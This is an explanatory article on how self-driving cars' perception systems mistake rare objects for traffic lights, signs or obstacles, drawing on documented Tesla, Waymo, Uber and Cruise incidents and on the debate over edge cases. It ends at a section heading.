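# Why self-driving cars misread unusual objects, and whether covering more rare cases prevents it

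## How an automated car reads lights, signs and obstacles

Self-driving cars sometimes mistake a rare object for a familiar one. For example, a car's software might report a green balloon caught on a wire above an intersection as a green traffic light, because the two have about the same colour and position. This example is hypothetical and not based on a documented incident. The nearest known report is much weaker, a forum post by RNHurt, a Tesla owner in Kentucky. *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights* describes LED street lamps that glow purple because their coating has failed, and that the car's display shows as extra green lights at almost every intersection. The owner did not know whether the car would act on them. *Resolving Edge Cases in ADAS & Autonomous Driving* (2022), a brochure from the lidar maker AEye, gives a different example, in which a car mistakes a harmless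 balloon floating across the road for an obstacle.

How much a misreading matters depends partly on whether someone in the car is supervising it. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steer and brake while a human driver supervises. A driver using Tesla's system remains fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic signals, according to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A driverless car has no supervising driver inside. Waymo, the best-known operator, runs nearly 4,000 driverless cars across 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*.

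### From image to decision

Both kinds of car need a perception system, meaning the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, signals and free space. In a modular design, engineers build this system as a chain of separate stages that sends its result to a planner, which decides how to drive. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) describes the traffic-light part of such a chain, built for a University of Toronto research car, in enough detail to follow one image through it.

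Two forward cameras supply the image, one with a narrow view and a range of about 64 metres, the other with a wide view and a range of about 30 metres. In a single pass, a neural network draws a box around each object it detects as a traffic light and gives the box a label and a confidence value. The team's data has thirteen labels, such as a three-bulb red or a five-bulb red with a green left arrow, but none for a balloon. The network can therefore either draw no box around a balloon or draw one and label it as a traffic light.

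Next comes matching to a prior map, a stored map that tells the car where lights, signs and lanes should be. The software works out the car's position from GPS and motion sensors, picks the mapped lights nearby and calculates where each should appear in the image. It then pairs mapped lights with detected boxes. Every possible pair of a mapped light $i$ and a box $j$ gets a cost

$$c(i,j) = c_{L2} + c_{\text{type}},$$

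where $c_{L2}$ measures how far the two boxes differ in position and size, and becomes infinite beyond a set limit. The second term is zero if the type of light agrees with the map and infinite if it does not. The software picks the set of one-to-one pairs with the lowest total cost.

A box drawn around a balloon far from any mapped light would have no match on the map. The Toronto software keeps unmatched boxes because maps go out of date and the car would otherwise miss newly installed lights. It estimates their distance from the standard size of a traffic light, so a balloon 30 centimetres tall and 15 metres away would be recorded as a metre-tall light 50 metres away. Keeping unmatched boxes can therefore lead the car to report lights that do not exist. Other designs search for lights only where the map predicts them, which reduces these false reports but, as Wu and colleagues point out,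 fails when the map is wrong or the car has misjudged its own position.

Tracking then links the boxes over time. The software starts a track only after a light has appeared in two consecutive frames, and stops reporting a light after more than fifteen frames without observing it. The two-frame wait relies on the stated assumption that false detections are scattered and will rarely recur in the same place. That seems reasonable for a stray reflection, but much less so for a balloon tied to a wire, which stays in place. The wait is also short, since two frames take less than a twentieth of a second at the pipeline's tested speed of 54 frames per second.

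The last stage before planning smooths the colour. It uses a hidden Markov model, a standard method for estimating a state that one can observe only through noisy readings. Traffic lights follow fixed sequences, so the model holds a table $A$ of how likely each state is to follow each other state, and updates its belief $\alpha$ with every frame:

$$\alpha_t \propto c_t \odot (A^{\top}\alpha_{t-1}).$$

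The filter adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the light has changed, then multiplies it, state by state, by the new evidence $c_t$ from the detector. In an invented example with only two colours, each persists from frame to frame with probability 0.98, the belief in red is 95%, and the detector's evidence shifts to 70 to 30 in favour of green. The belief in red falls to about 85% after one such frame, 69% after two and 48% after three, so red remains the more likely colour after a one-frame error but not after one that lasts three frames.

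On about 10,000 test images, tracking and smoothing raised the share of correct labels from 92.8% to 96.0%. Matching to the map had not changed that share, but it had cut the average error in a light's position from 1.19 metres to 0.39. These are good results for the problems the team set out to solve, such as flashing lights and lights hidden behind a passer-by. The images show real signals at a closed track and a test facility, so the 96.0% doesn't measure how the pipeline treats a decoy.

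The planner receives the finished list and has to determine which light governs the car's own lane. This step is a separate source of error. In the same forum thread as the purple street lamps, an owner in Milan mentions squares where the car treats a green light meant for other traffic as its own. If the balloon hangs beside real lights that show red, the list contains a contradiction, and the car's response depends on the rule the engineers chose for such conflicts.

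Signs go through similar steps. *Zeus* (2020) describes an earlier Toronto car whose software compares the size of each detected sign with its expected size and discards those that don't match. The software also keeps the last ten labels for each sign, so that one bad frame does not determine the result. With obstacles, the car needs to detect that something solid is in its path before it needs to identify the object, and it can use other sensors as well as cameras to detect it.

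An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned network that goes from sensor data to a driving plan. It need not contain a box labelled "green light", a two-frame rule or a cost table, so an engineer who wants to know why the car moved may have no intermediate list to inspect. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman says the appeal of such networks is that they make sophisticated behaviour easier to get with less engineering at the start.

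### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light at each point of its image. It shows an object's direction precisely, but the distance can only be inferred. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that returns after time $t$ has reflected off something at distance $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Many thousands of these measurements make a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but the shift in frequency of the returning wave also gives the speed at which an object is moving toward or away from the car.

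Only a car's cameras can read the colour of a traffic light, because only they record the light the lamp gives off. Lidar and radar receive echoes of their own signals, and the echo from a signal head is the same whichever lamp is lit. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011), an early paper from Google, says the state of a standard traffic light "can only be perceived visually". MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* makes the same point, but adds that lidar works well in low light and glare, where cameras struggle.

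This leaves lights less protected against camera errors than obstacles are. Lidar or radar may still detect a lorry that the camera misses against a bright sky, but no other sensor on the car can check whether a light is green. Lidar could in principle distinguish a balloon from a metal housing with three lenses by its shape, though Wu and colleagues note that the limited vertical view of lidar units can keep them from detecting overhead lights at all. The only remaining independent check is the map, which records where lights are but not what colour they show.

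### Why a false green costs more than a false red

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is. A false green is a false positive in which the system reports a green light that does not exist. When the system mistakes a real red light for green, it also produces a false negative, because it fails to report the red.

A false red or a false stop sign makes the car brake for nothing, while a false green can send it into cross traffic. In a case listed by the AI Incident Database, a Tesla braked needlessly because it repeatedly mistook a low moon for a yellow light. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that another braked for a stop sign printed on a billboard. An NHTSA notice lists six crashes, four of them with injuries, in which a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged entered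 an intersection against a red light and hit or was hit by other vehicles. These crashes show the danger of entering on red, but the notice does not establish that the software had read the lights as green, and in at least some cases the car had first come to a complete stop.

A little arithmetic turns the difference in cost into a rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the light really is green, $C_{go}$ the cost of driving on a red and $C_{stop}$ the cost of stopping at a green. Going is the better choice only if

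$$p > \frac{C_{go}}{C_{go} + C_{stop}}.$$

If driving on a red is a thousand times as bad as stopping at a green, the car should go only when $p$, the estimated probability that the light is green, exceeds 0.999. This rule works only if $p$ is accurate, and a network's confidence tends to be too high for objects that were not in its training data.

Designers build in the same caution by cruder means. The software in *Zeus* assumes that every light is red by default. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a car which knows where to expect lights could treat a missing one as red. It also suggests a separate safety claim for how often a detector mistakes red for green, since this is the error that matters most and an overall accuracy figure would hide it. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, describes a feature that slows the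 car for every detected light, even a green one, until the driver presses the accelerator or, under certain conditions, a car ahead goes through.

Stopping has its own risks. The same manual warns that halting at a green light may confuse other drivers and result in a collision, injury or death. Defaulting to red also helps only when the camera fails to find the light. The balloon, mistaken for a green light, would override that default unless the car also required a green to come from a place where the map shows a light.

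### What counts as an edge case

A learned detector depends on its training distribution, which is the range of situations its examples were drawn from and how often each occurs. An out-of-distribution object is one unlike those examples, or so rare that it is missing from them. For example, *Zeus* describes a detector that was trained only on red and green lights. When a traffic light was switched off, the detector labeled it almost at random.

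Koopman distinguishes three kinds of outlier and illustrates the first two with road surfaces. Suppose the training data form two clusters of points, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both, and the system has no basis for a response. The third kind is harder to picture as a distant point because it combines familiar things, such as a stop sign, a pole and a person, which any respectable data set includes. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they intend to, and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Waymo has had a similar problem. Hogan's *Waymo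 Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports a recall over, among other things, intersections under manual control, where the officer and the traffic light are each familiar but the difficulty is that the officer overrules the light.

Researchers have tried to classify such cases, which they often call "corner cases" and the industry calls "edge cases". Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort them into five levels by how hard they should be to detect. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists are based on what people find strange. They note that an earlier list of this kind counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated systems on sale operate only in traffic jams. They use only the data to define a corner case. A sensor reading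 $x$ with true label $y$ is a corner case if its probability in the training set is close to zero, $P(x,y) \approx 0$. They call the case "semantic" when an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, and "covariate" when the whole image has changed, as in fog. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Level | Examples given by Breitenstein and colleagues | Type according to Schmidt and colleagues |
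|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels; glare at the end of a tunnel | Covariate |
| Domain | Heavy snow; driving on the left in Britain | Covariate |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration | Semantic |
| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Partly outside the scheme, since one image lacks the context |

Koopman also defines an edge case by the data, as anything absent from it or under-represented in it, however common people may think it is. Heavy parkas in summer qualify, and so do construction vests if the training drives avoided construction zones. Entrepreneur reports that a federal regulator told Waymo that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme" edge cases. Under Koopman's data-based definition, the regulator can be right about how often these scenes occur and they can still be edge cases for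 the car. Koopman also holds that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by the car shows that it has met an edge case. This is less useful because it makes "edge cases cause the errors" true by definition. Schmidt and colleagues' definition avoids this circularity because one can measure how sparse the data is without waiting for the car to fail.

The balloon is a new object if the training images contain no balloons, and a known object in an unusual place if they contain plenty at parties and car dealerships. Either way, the detector may not flag it as an outlier, because a round green patch at the height of a signal could fall close to the cluster of real green lights.

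There are three main positions on how to deal with misreadings. The first is to find the missing cases in recorded drives or simulation and train on them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) proposes this, and Tech Brew (2026) reports that the robotaxi developer Motional takes the same approach. Second, Koopman holds that rare cases are practically endless, so developers must accept that some will always be missing. The third position is to build the car so that a single misreading does no harm, using cross-checks between sensors and maps, and remote assistance, in which human staff answer a driverless car's requests for help.

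## Objects mistaken for traffic lights and signs

Most of the documented cases come from videos or photographs that car owners posted online and news sites then reported. In some cases, an object resembles a light or sign in colour and shape, as a restaurant logo can. In others, an object such as a billboard carries a picture of a sign. In the rest, the light or sign is real but does not apply to the car that detects it.

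### Similar colour and shape

The oldest case involves Honda and the logo of the Japanese ramen chain Tenkaippin, a red disc with an uneven white line across it that looks much like a no-entry sign. In December 2017 the owner of a Honda N-BOX posted a picture of the car's display showing a no-entry sign in response to the logo, according to the news site SoraNews24 (2018). In September 2018 another driver posted the same warning from the car park of a Tenkaippin restaurant.

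Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* describes the feature behind the warning, which uses a camera to recognise certain signs, including no-entry signs, and displays them to the driver. The description does not mention braking or steering, so the logo could cause a needless warning but would not make the car stop. According to a Honda manual hosted by ManualsLib, the car may also display a sign that does not exist when something nearby, such as a signboard, has a similar colour or shape.

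Tesla released its Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in April 2020. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) recounts that soon afterwards an owner filmed his car on a 40 mph road as it began to slow for a Burger King sign and then drove on. Mashed's *How A Smart Car Glitch Led To A Burger King Whopper Promotion* quotes the driver complaining that the car took the sign for a stop sign "over and over again". Burger King used the video in an advertisement and, on 23 June 2020, offered a free Whopper to people who posted pictures of the same error.

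The advertisement makes the case harder to judge. Gizmodo Australia noticed that someone had apparently altered the car's map display, probably to remove Tesla's branding and hide the location. *Autopilot Whopper*, by the advertising agency Publicis, claims that some cars stopped at the restaurants, which is more than Business Insider describes. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) repeated the story with the caveat that it holds only if the campaign "is to be believed". Electrek checked posts from several Tesla owners who joined the promotion and found that none had reproduced the error. That is only weak evidence that the error wasn't real, since a one-day burger offer is a poor test and people could post any picture with the hashtag. Business Insider also reports that Tesla fixed the bug in a later update, which suggests that the error was real even if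 the advertisement exaggerated it.

*Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader, 2020) describes a case from October 2020, shown in a video by a Reddit user called cyntrex. A Tesla Model 3 faced two vertical flags at a Coop service station, and its screen showed traffic lights that flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the flags. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) attributes the colours to the round letters "o", printed in red and orange, and adds that the car was stationary. The video is more convincing than a single photograph would be because it shows the icons changing together with the flags. Smoothing like the Toronto car's might have steadied the colour, but the car would still have listed a traffic light.

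On 23 July 2021 a Tesla owner, named by Input as Jordan Nelson, posted a video in which his car's screen showed the moon as a yellow traffic light. The car was on a highway, and the moon was unusually yellow and low that night. Another owner replied with a video of the same thing, so the error wasn't limited to one car. Nelson tweeted that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*. The slowing is less certain than the wrong icon, since the AI Incident Database says only that the error "allegedly" caused it.

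Cars can also mistake the sun for a traffic light. In a forum post, *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, an owner from Kansas City describes driving on a highway under a low sun that haze had turned slightly orange. The car's screen showed one yellow light after another. He was using only Tesla's cruise control, and the car drove normally. Business Insider mentions other owners whose cars mistook the sun for a red light.

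The sun and moon are common sights, so Business Insider objects to treating the moon as an extreme case. It argues that a competent system should recognise that the moon is hundreds of thousands of miles away. But a camera can only infer distance, and a moon low over the road can appear about where a signal would be.

### Pictures of signs

In April 2021 Andy Weedman found that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives he noticed a billboard with a large stop sign printed on it. Futurism reports that he then filmed the car, with Autopilot engaged, slowing from 35 mph to a stop in the middle of the road.

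This is the best-supported of the Tesla cases. The error recurred at one place over several drives, the owner looked for the cause and then filmed it happening again, and the car came to a full stop rather than only displaying an icon. Nobody covered the billboard to see whether the car would then drive on, but a random fault would be unlikely to keep recurring at the same spot. Weedman expected more training to solve such cases. Futurism cites a counterargument from the car site Jalopnik that software trained to ignore signs on billboards might start to ignore real signs too.

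A driverless car responded similarly to a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, wore the shirt and stepped out from behind parked cars in front of Waymo's Jaguars, which stopped. Viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian who seemed about to walk into the road, so Carr repeated the test from the pavement. Carscoops reports that a car still stopped. Results at night were mixed, perhaps because a shirt reflects less light than a real sign. According to CarExpert, a stopped car drove on once Carr hid the shirt or walked away.

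Hiding the shirt is the most informative part of Carr's test, because he stays in place and only the sign disappears. The evidence would be stronger with a count of the trials and a comparison in which Carr stood at the same spot in a plain shirt from the start. Waymo, which could check its own logs, did not immediately answer Carscoops' request for comment. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, states as fact that the software took the shirt for a real traffic signal, which Carr's videos cannot establish. The entry records no harm.

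Carr guesses that the car mistook him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, the car responded as it should to a real worker, and the case resembles Koopman's example of the worker holding the pole. A car that ignored all stop signs near people's bodies would also ignore the ones that real road workers hold. In January 2025, Futurism reported a related problem in which a Waymo car stopped in front of a worker who was pointing a real stop sign at it and giving hand signals, and would not make its left turn. Futurism could not establish whether the sign or the gestures had kept the car from turning.

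### Real lights and signs that do not apply

On 2 June 2021, according to the AI Incident Database, a Tesla Model 3 on a highway followed a truck carrying traffic lights. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* describes the owner's video of the car's screen. The car was travelling at about 80 mph with Autopilot engaged, and the screen showed traffic lights streaming out of the back of the truck and flying over the car. A second clip showed the cause, three unlit traffic lights on the truck.

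The detector correctly identified the traffic lights but had no way to recognise them as cargo. The stream of icons suggests that the software treated traffic lights as stationary, which they nearly always are. It seems to have placed each light at a fixed point on the road, then detected the same cargo again and placed another once the car had passed that point. At 80 mph a car covers about 36 metres per second, so it would pass a light placed 50 metres ahead in less than a second and a half. None of the reports mentions braking. Jalopnik expected that Tesla could write a special rule for this truck, but such a rule would fail when a truck carried lights of a different design.

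More often, the object is a real traffic light beside the road that governs another lane. Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD makes dangerous mistake in unfamiliar territory* describes a May 2026 video by Maximilian Bladt, a driver in the Netherlands, which had approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) the month before. His car braked in the left lane despite a clear green light. The separate signal for the lane to its right was red, and the article suggests that the software may have applied that signal to the wrong lane. A second Dutch owner reported the same behaviour on the same road, between De Bilt and Utrecht, and said his car also read the 30 km/h signs of a parallel road.

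A chance fault is unlikely because two owners had the same trouble on the same stretch of road. Their reports don't prove that the neighbouring red light was the cause, because neither owner could see the software's record of which signal it had selected. The speed signs are easier to explain, since the owner could name the road they belonged to. Honda's manual also describes that error, giving the example of a speed limit sign at a junction that applies to the side road.

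### The toy sign in Atlanta

A case from May 2026 looks at first like another misread sign. For weeks, empty Waymo cars had been driving into a cul-de-sac in Atlanta and turning round, up to 50 an hour by one neighbour's estimate. A resident put a children's road sign in the street. A neighbour told WSB-TV that it kept the cars out and that eight of them were at one point "stuck trying to figure out how to turn around".

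The sign probably just blocked the cars' way, so on the available evidence this case isn't a misreading. Carscoops' *Dozens Of Empty Waymo Robotaxis Keep Circling An Atlanta Cul-De-Sac For Hours* describes the sign as fluorescent green with a picture of a child, and reports that the cars attempted three-point turns. A car that took it for an official warning about children should have slowed down and continued, while a car facing a blocked road would be expected to turn round. Artvoice reports that residents intended the sign as an obstruction. Waymo's statement deals only with the routing that had sent the cars there, so the company has not confirmed either explanation.

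### Wrong icons and wrong manoeuvres

A wrong icon on a screen is a perception error, but it may not change how the car drives. The table lists perception errors separately from changes in driving for the cases above, except the toy sign and the worker with a real stop sign.

| Object and date | System | What the system reported | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenkaippin logo, 2017 and 2018 | Honda sign recognition | No-entry sign | Nothing; the feature only warns |
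| Burger King sign, spring 2020 | Tesla | Stop sign, by the driver's account | Slowed, then drove on |
| Coop flags, October 2020 | Tesla | Red and yellow lights | Stood still throughout |
| Stop sign on a billboard, April 2021 | Tesla | Stop sign, by the owner's account | Braked from 35 mph to a stop |
| Truck carrying signals, June 2021 | Tesla | A stream of traffic lights | No braking reported |
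| Low moon, July 2021 | Tesla | Yellow light | Kept slowing, by the owner's account |
| Low sun, date unknown | Tesla, cruise control only | Yellow lights | Drove normally |
| Stop sign on a T-shirt, May 2024 | Waymo driverless car | Unknown | Stopped, less reliably at night |
| Red light for the next lane, May 2026 | Tesla | Unknown | Braked at a green light |

Five of the nine errors apparently changed the car's speed, and in all five the car slowed or stopped when it should have driven on.

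The moon and sun cases probably differed because of the software that was switched on. In 2021, owners had to turn on Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control themselves, and when it is on, a phantom yellow light can make the car brake. The Kansas City owner did not have Full Self-Driving, and for him the same icon was only a curiosity. An owner who reports a harmless wrong icon may therefore have found an error that would make another car brake on a highway.

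The screen is also an imperfect guide to what the planner used. *First-hand Reports*, a driver's log of trips with Tesla's system in Australia in 2026, describes a highway with a limit of 80 km/h. The screen showed 80, but the car would not hold more than about 60 on its own, so a correct display can't prove that the car is acting on it. On another road, with a limit of 50, the screen showed 30. In its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA plans to assess separately how well the system detects signals, displays them and responds to them.

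### The limits of owners' videos

Seven of the nine cases in the table involve Teslas, but this is weak evidence that Tesla's software makes more of these errors than other makers' software. A Tesla continuously displays the lights and signs it detects, so an owner can film a mistake even when it doesn't affect how the car drives. The Honda error was also noticed through a dashboard icon. Carr filmed the Waymo cars from outside, so he could record only their movements and would have missed any misreading of a flag that didn't change how a car moved.

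The number of cars also affects how many errors are reported. NHTSA estimates that about 2.9 million Teslas have had some version of Full Self-Driving, while Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars. There are roughly 700 of those Teslas for every Waymo, and most have an owner who may post about errors. The cases show that an error is possible but not how often it happens, because none includes a count of the times a car passed a similar object without trouble.

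The amount of press coverage can also mislead, because several articles about one clip are still one piece of evidence. The AI Incident Database has one report on the Coop flags and two on the truck, which are a tweet and a news article about the same footage. The clips seldom show which software version the car was running or whether the driver touched a pedal.

*First-hand Reports*, one driver's log, is useful because it records good driving alongside bad. None of its first 60 entries describes an object mistaken for a traffic light. One driver's trips over a few months are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that such errors are not an everyday event for this system. Video can also be hard to interpret. In one entry, the driver asks whether the car had just run a red light, "or almost?", even though he has footage from the front camera.

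The evidence on lookalikes may also be out of date. The Tesla cases with a known date in which an object only resembled a light or sign, or carried a picture of one, are from 2020 and 2021, and Tesla has replaced its software many times since. The 2026 case from the Netherlands involves a real light. Newer software may handle lookalikes better, or the press may have stopped reporting wrong icons once the feature was no longer new.

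### Whether any case is a false green

None of the nine errors was reported as a false green. The objects were mistaken for red or yellow lights, stop signs or a no-entry sign, though the reports on the truck don't give a colour for its stream of lights. The only known false greens are the purple street lamps shown as green lights on the Kentucky owner's screen, and only one person has reported them. In the same thread, the Milan owner describes the reverse of the Dutch case. That error could be just as dangerous, but it involves applying a real green light to the wrong traffic.

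The allegations NHTSA summarises about Teslas running red lights do not mention any object that a car mistook for a green light. Such reports also give little evidence of the cause. In NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2026), for example, an owner describes a car that stopped at a red light for a left turn, then accelerated into the intersection while the light was still red and cross traffic was moving. The driver braked. The description is consistent with the software misreading the signal, following one meant for another lane or making a planning error unrelated to perception.

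Recognising too many green lights is not safer than recognising too few, although Business Insider ends its survey of the Tesla cases by saying that it is arguably safer for the cars to recognise too many traffic lights and stop signs than too few.

The lack of documented false greens is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because this error is harder to notice. On an open road, a driver can notice a false stop sign because the car brakes for no reason, but after a false green the car drives on as it would have anyway, perhaps displaying an icon. The error would have been even harder to notice with Tesla's early traffic-light feature, which slowed the car for green lights too. A false green makes the car move dangerously only where the real signal is red, and a driver who has to brake there will probably report that the car ran a red light, without knowing what it had detected.

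## Unusual objects missed or misjudged as obstacles

Collisions with obstacles leave better evidence than misread lights and signs do. An owner's clip shows only the car's screen or movements, while an accident investigator can read the car's logs, and US manufacturers must describe a safety defect to the regulator when they recall a vehicle. These records sometimes show which stage of the system failed. The car may fail to detect an object, detect it but mislabel it, or label it correctly but mispredict how it will move. Sometimes the software has all the information it needs but gives the object too little priority when it plans a path.

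The remedy depends on the stage at which the error occurs. More training images of flooded roads might help a car that mistakes water for dry asphalt, but not a car that detects the water and drives on.

### The woman with the bicycle in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system. The operator in the car was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

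The car's logs show that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor fault. The failure was therefore more complicated than some commentators assumed when they concluded, after the police released video from the car, that the system had simply not recognised a visible person.

The failure came from how the software predicted movement. It labelled objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, if unknown, "other". It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it lay directly in the car's path. To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the positions where it had already detected the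 object. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history and began again.

The software kept changing its label for the woman, and none of its predictions up to 2.5 seconds before impact put her in the car's path. It first labelled her a vehicle, based on radar. At 5.2 seconds before impact, lidar detected her, but the software treated her as a new, unknown object and predicted that she would stay where she was. At 4.2 seconds it changed the label back to vehicle, which left her without a tracking history, so it still predicted that she would not move. The label then held for three tenths of a second, long enough for the software to predict movement, but it predicted a vehicle driving along the lane to the car's left. Over the next second or so, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and the prediction switched between standing still and driving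 along the left lane. At 2.6 seconds the software labelled her a stationary bicycle, and at 2.5 seconds a bicycle travelling along the left lane.

At 1.5 seconds the software again classified her as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane. It planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds it labelled her a bicycle fully in the car's path, and it could no longer steer round her.

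The lane widths in the NTSB's report imply that she covered about 30 feet across the road in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. At that pace, she would have moved about five feet toward the car's lane between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. The software threw away the positions that showed she was crossing.

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, so a correct label would have helped only if it had stayed the same long enough for the software to predict a path from her measured speed. A pedestrian crossing at that spot was foreseeable, since the median had a brick path that looked like a walkway and the city had put up four signs telling people not to cross. By Koopman's definition, she was still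 an edge case for the software.

### The last second before impact

Once the software detected the emergency, a one-second pause kept it from braking. Uber had added this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that the car would brake or swerve violently in response to false positives, the kind of error that made a Tesla brake for a billboard. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. By the end of the pause, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

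The relabelling probably mattered more than the pause. Uber's software limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within those limits from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped within the same limits in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction even that late could have prevented the crash.

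The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Volvo's own emergency braking, another potential backup, was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through newer software, which reportedly labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on the crash it had studied most closely. The newer version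 also contained other changes, so the result can't show which change made the difference.

### The white trailer in Florida

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a refrigerated semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla said at the time that Autopilot, its driver assistance system, had failed to detect the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky". In *Investigation PE 16-007*, written for NHTSA, Habib reports from the car's data that Autopilot was on, the emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver did not brake or steer.

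The NTSB's finding was broader than Tesla's explanation, which suggests an unlucky combination of colours. According to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, the agency determined that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so. NHTSA likewise noted that emergency braking systems of that generation, across the industry, were not designed to work reliably in crossing collisions.

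This case is a detection failure because the car missed the trailer. But a truck crossing a highway is an ordinary sight, and the car might also have missed a trailer of another colour. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, which makes unusual light a less convincing explanation for the first crash. The NTSB attributed the 2019 crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which resulted from overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla for not restricting the system to the conditions it was designed for.

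### Vehicles that bend or travel at an angle

The remaining cases involve driverless cars, and most led to recalls. Recalling a driverless fleet usually means installing new software, which the company can do itself because it owns the cars. The company describes the defect in a Part 573 report, a form that manufacturers file with NHTSA. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause in any of the five reports quoted below. The best available guide to which stage failed is usually Waymo's own description of the defect.

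In March 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at low speed. Cruise explained that the car had detected both halves of the bus, but then the rear half hid the front half from view. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front half, even though the rear half, directly ahead, was slowing. Cruise recalled 300 cars and updated their software. The error was almost the reverse of Uber's, where the software discarded old information that it needed. Software must therefore keep an object's history and also recognise when new measurements should override it.

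In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its system "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, so the software may have expected the pickup to swing back into line, but Waymo did not say what the software predicted.

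Nobody was hurt, and both collisions were at low relative speed. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", which is plausible because the pickup was being towed backwards and its front wheels had to be turned well to one side for it to travel like that. But the second collision shows that rarity alone can understate the risk. Two cars with the same software are likely to misjudge a strange load in the same way, whereas two human drivers may well not, so a single rare object can cause several crashes if it travels through an area with many robotaxis.

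### Poles, gates and chains

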